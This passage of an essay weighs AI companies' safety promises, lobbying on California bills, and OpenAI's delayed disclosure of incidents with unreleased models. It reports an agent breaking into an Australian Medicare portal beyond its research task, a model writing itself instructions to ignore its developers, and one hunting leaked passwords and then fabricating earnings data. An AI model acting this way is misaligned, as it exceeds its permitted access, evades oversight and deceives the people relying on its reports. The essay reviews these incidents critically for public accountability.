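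The new condition also fails when it is most needed. When neither of two companies has a significant lead, a rule like Anthropic's wouldn't require either to wait, however dangerous their models were. That was roughly the situation in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI kept overtaking each other. Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's pause that August, and its new policy probably wouldn't have required it to, even if its safeguards had been too weak.

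An earlier revision had worse timing. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. It may have been correcting a rule it had written too broadly. Still, if a company followed a safety strategy only while it was convenient, we would expect it to weaken its promises just before they applied.

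Tegmark told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". But at about the same time, Anthropic kept a different promise by refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

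Anthropic recovered some of that loss when Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, though it could hardly have counted on that. The two decisions suggest that Anthropic will give up a customer for a principle but is much less willing to give up its place at the frontier, which a promise to pause would require.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and said that over four years it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence.

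The promise was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by one date, though many people understood it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date, and went on to use 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. It would have promised 20 units out of 4,000, or 0.5%.

Even so, OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, reportedly without ever giving it the computing power it had been promised. When US senators asked about this that summer, OpenAI replied that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company".

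OpenAI was partly right, because it said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute and so hadn't promised all the computing power to one of them. But it had promised that computing power for a specific problem, aligning superintelligence. "AI safety" is a much wider category and might include teaching ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI needs to do anyway to sell the product. The strongest criticism is therefore that OpenAI redefined the promise so that ordinary spending could fulfil it.

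OpenAI can't defend this as learning, because it denies having changed anything. It also hasn't clearly broken its promise, since the four years run until July 2027. The promise had no yearly schedule or outside checks, so OpenAI could fall behind for a long time without formally breaking it. The episode looks worse because keeping the promise would probably take only half a percent of OpenAI's computing power. If a company can't find that much, it is unlikely to keep a promise that requires giving up a launch.

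### Laws that would bind every developer

Both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revision rest on the fear that careless rivals will gain if a careful company waits. A law would remove much of that fear by binding the rivals too. So a developer that blames its rivals for its haste should welcome strict rules for everyone, unless it has good objections to the particular rules. Tegmark thinks the race might have been milder if AI companies had lobbied to make their own promises legally binding.

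Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. A year later California's legislature considered SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required outside audits and forbidden developers to release any such model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress should make such rules and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it.

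Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of most penalties that would apply before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, it wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

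SB 53 can make companies explain why they weakened a commitment, but it can't block a model's release. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was earning every ten minutes by November 2026. Both companies responded more favorably to SB 53 than to SB 1047, which could have blocked a release. That fits the commercial explanation, although SB 1047 also had critics with no commercial interest, including academics who thought it would harm open research.

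Legal duties seem to have already affected OpenAI's rules. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. One of the risks the framework covers is "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework a year earlier.

OpenAI asked for more regulation after the Hugging Face breach. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host and deploy their models, to secure the systems they control. It also calls for public institutions to have more capacity to test models before deployment. This goes further than SB 53, which involves no government testing.

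The proposal is some evidence that OpenAI is sincere, but weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024. After a summer of break-ins, OpenAI could expect new rules whether or not it supported them, and a company that helps write a law can usually make it less burdensome. A government test also doesn't stop a launch unless someone outside the company can act on the result. Only months earlier, OpenAI had objected to the government having a permanent role in approving GPT-5.6's users. It promised separate proposals on pacing frontier AI development, which will show more clearly how much freedom it would give up.

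### What the public learns about unreleased models

If OpenAI deploys models in steps to give society time to adapt, the public should learn promptly what the company's unreleased models can do and how they fail, because people can't prepare for a system they haven't heard of.

OpenAI does publicise what these models can do. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The public can't use the model, but mathematicians now know what it can do and can begin to adjust. OpenAI's March 2025 statement allows for this when it mentions releasing an AI's outputs instead of the AI.

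But a proof shows only where a model succeeded, not how often it gave wrong answers, whether it tried to leave its sandbox, or how well it could attack a hospital's network. People the model might harm need this information more than they need the proof.

OpenAI has been slower to share that kind of news. The worst delay came after one of its internal models broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the model to research medical spending. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then got into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed.

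| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the security flaw existed | 88 |
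| 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

The first 54 days were a failure of monitoring. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and didn't tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

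Waiting for the full facts left other people exposed, though companies with legal teams often do it. The flaw was still there when Services Australia checked on 15 September, so anyone else who found it during those 29 days could have used it. A two-line warning in August would have let the agency fix it.

OpenAI also said a lot about safety in the meantime. On 18 August it named two recent developments that had underscored the risks of more capable AI, and neither was the Australian breach. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a week before it emailed Services Australia. Nobody has shown that it withheld news of the breach to protect the launch, but OpenAI knew about the breach that week and governments deciding how much to trust the company did not.

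In *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, Hashim (2026) called the delay the clearest evidence yet that OpenAI wasn't identifying and disclosing such incidents appropriately. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

OpenAI's conduct can also be defended. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. It chose to look for old incidents and reported one that Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed. The government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*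 (2026) reports that Albanese afterwards said the company had been constructive and open. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a breach at another Australian agency a few days after the apology.

### Withholding a model and withholding the facts about it

A developer can reply that withholding dangerous capabilities from the public is part of the strategy. It would be unreasonable to demand that OpenAI release a model that can break into government websites so that society can adapt to it.

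That is a good reason to withhold access to the model, and sometimes technical details. If OpenAI had published its agent's method before Services Australia repaired the server, criminals could have copied it. But the company could have told the agency at once and the public after the repair while keeping the method secret, since saying that a model broke into a server doesn't help anyone else do it.

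Publishing some facts can itself be dangerous. A detailed account of a model's skill with pathogens might show terrorists which approaches work, and news of a new ability can lead rivals to speed up their own work. These are reasons to give the most sensitive findings to governments and outside evaluators first. They don't apply to much of what the public needs to know to adapt, such as how often models exceed their instructions and whether the developer noticed.

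OpenAI has begun to accept this distinction. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company disclosed six further incidents on 16 September. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family kept summaries of its own work and wrote instructions in them to ignore its developers' messages. In another, a model looked for leaked passwords to online services and then made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI made it public.

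The company also set itself a deadline of six business days to report an incident that is ready for disclosure, and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. If OpenAI had applied these deadlines to the Australian breach, counting from 12 August, it would have disclosed the breach by 20 or 28 August, before it launched Astra.

But the deadlines don't cover a case like that one. OpenAI generally puts complex incidents that involve other organisations on a slower track with no fixed limit, though it says it may issue an early notice. The promise is therefore weakest for the incidents in which delay can hurt outsiders most. A firm deadline for warning the affected organisation, separate from the one for telling the public, would fix this without revealing anything to attackers.

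Outside evaluators could also learn about unreleased models without anyone else getting access. In November OpenAI invited staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. How much this helps the public adapt will depend on what the evaluators may publish about a model's failures and whether they can publish it before the model's release.
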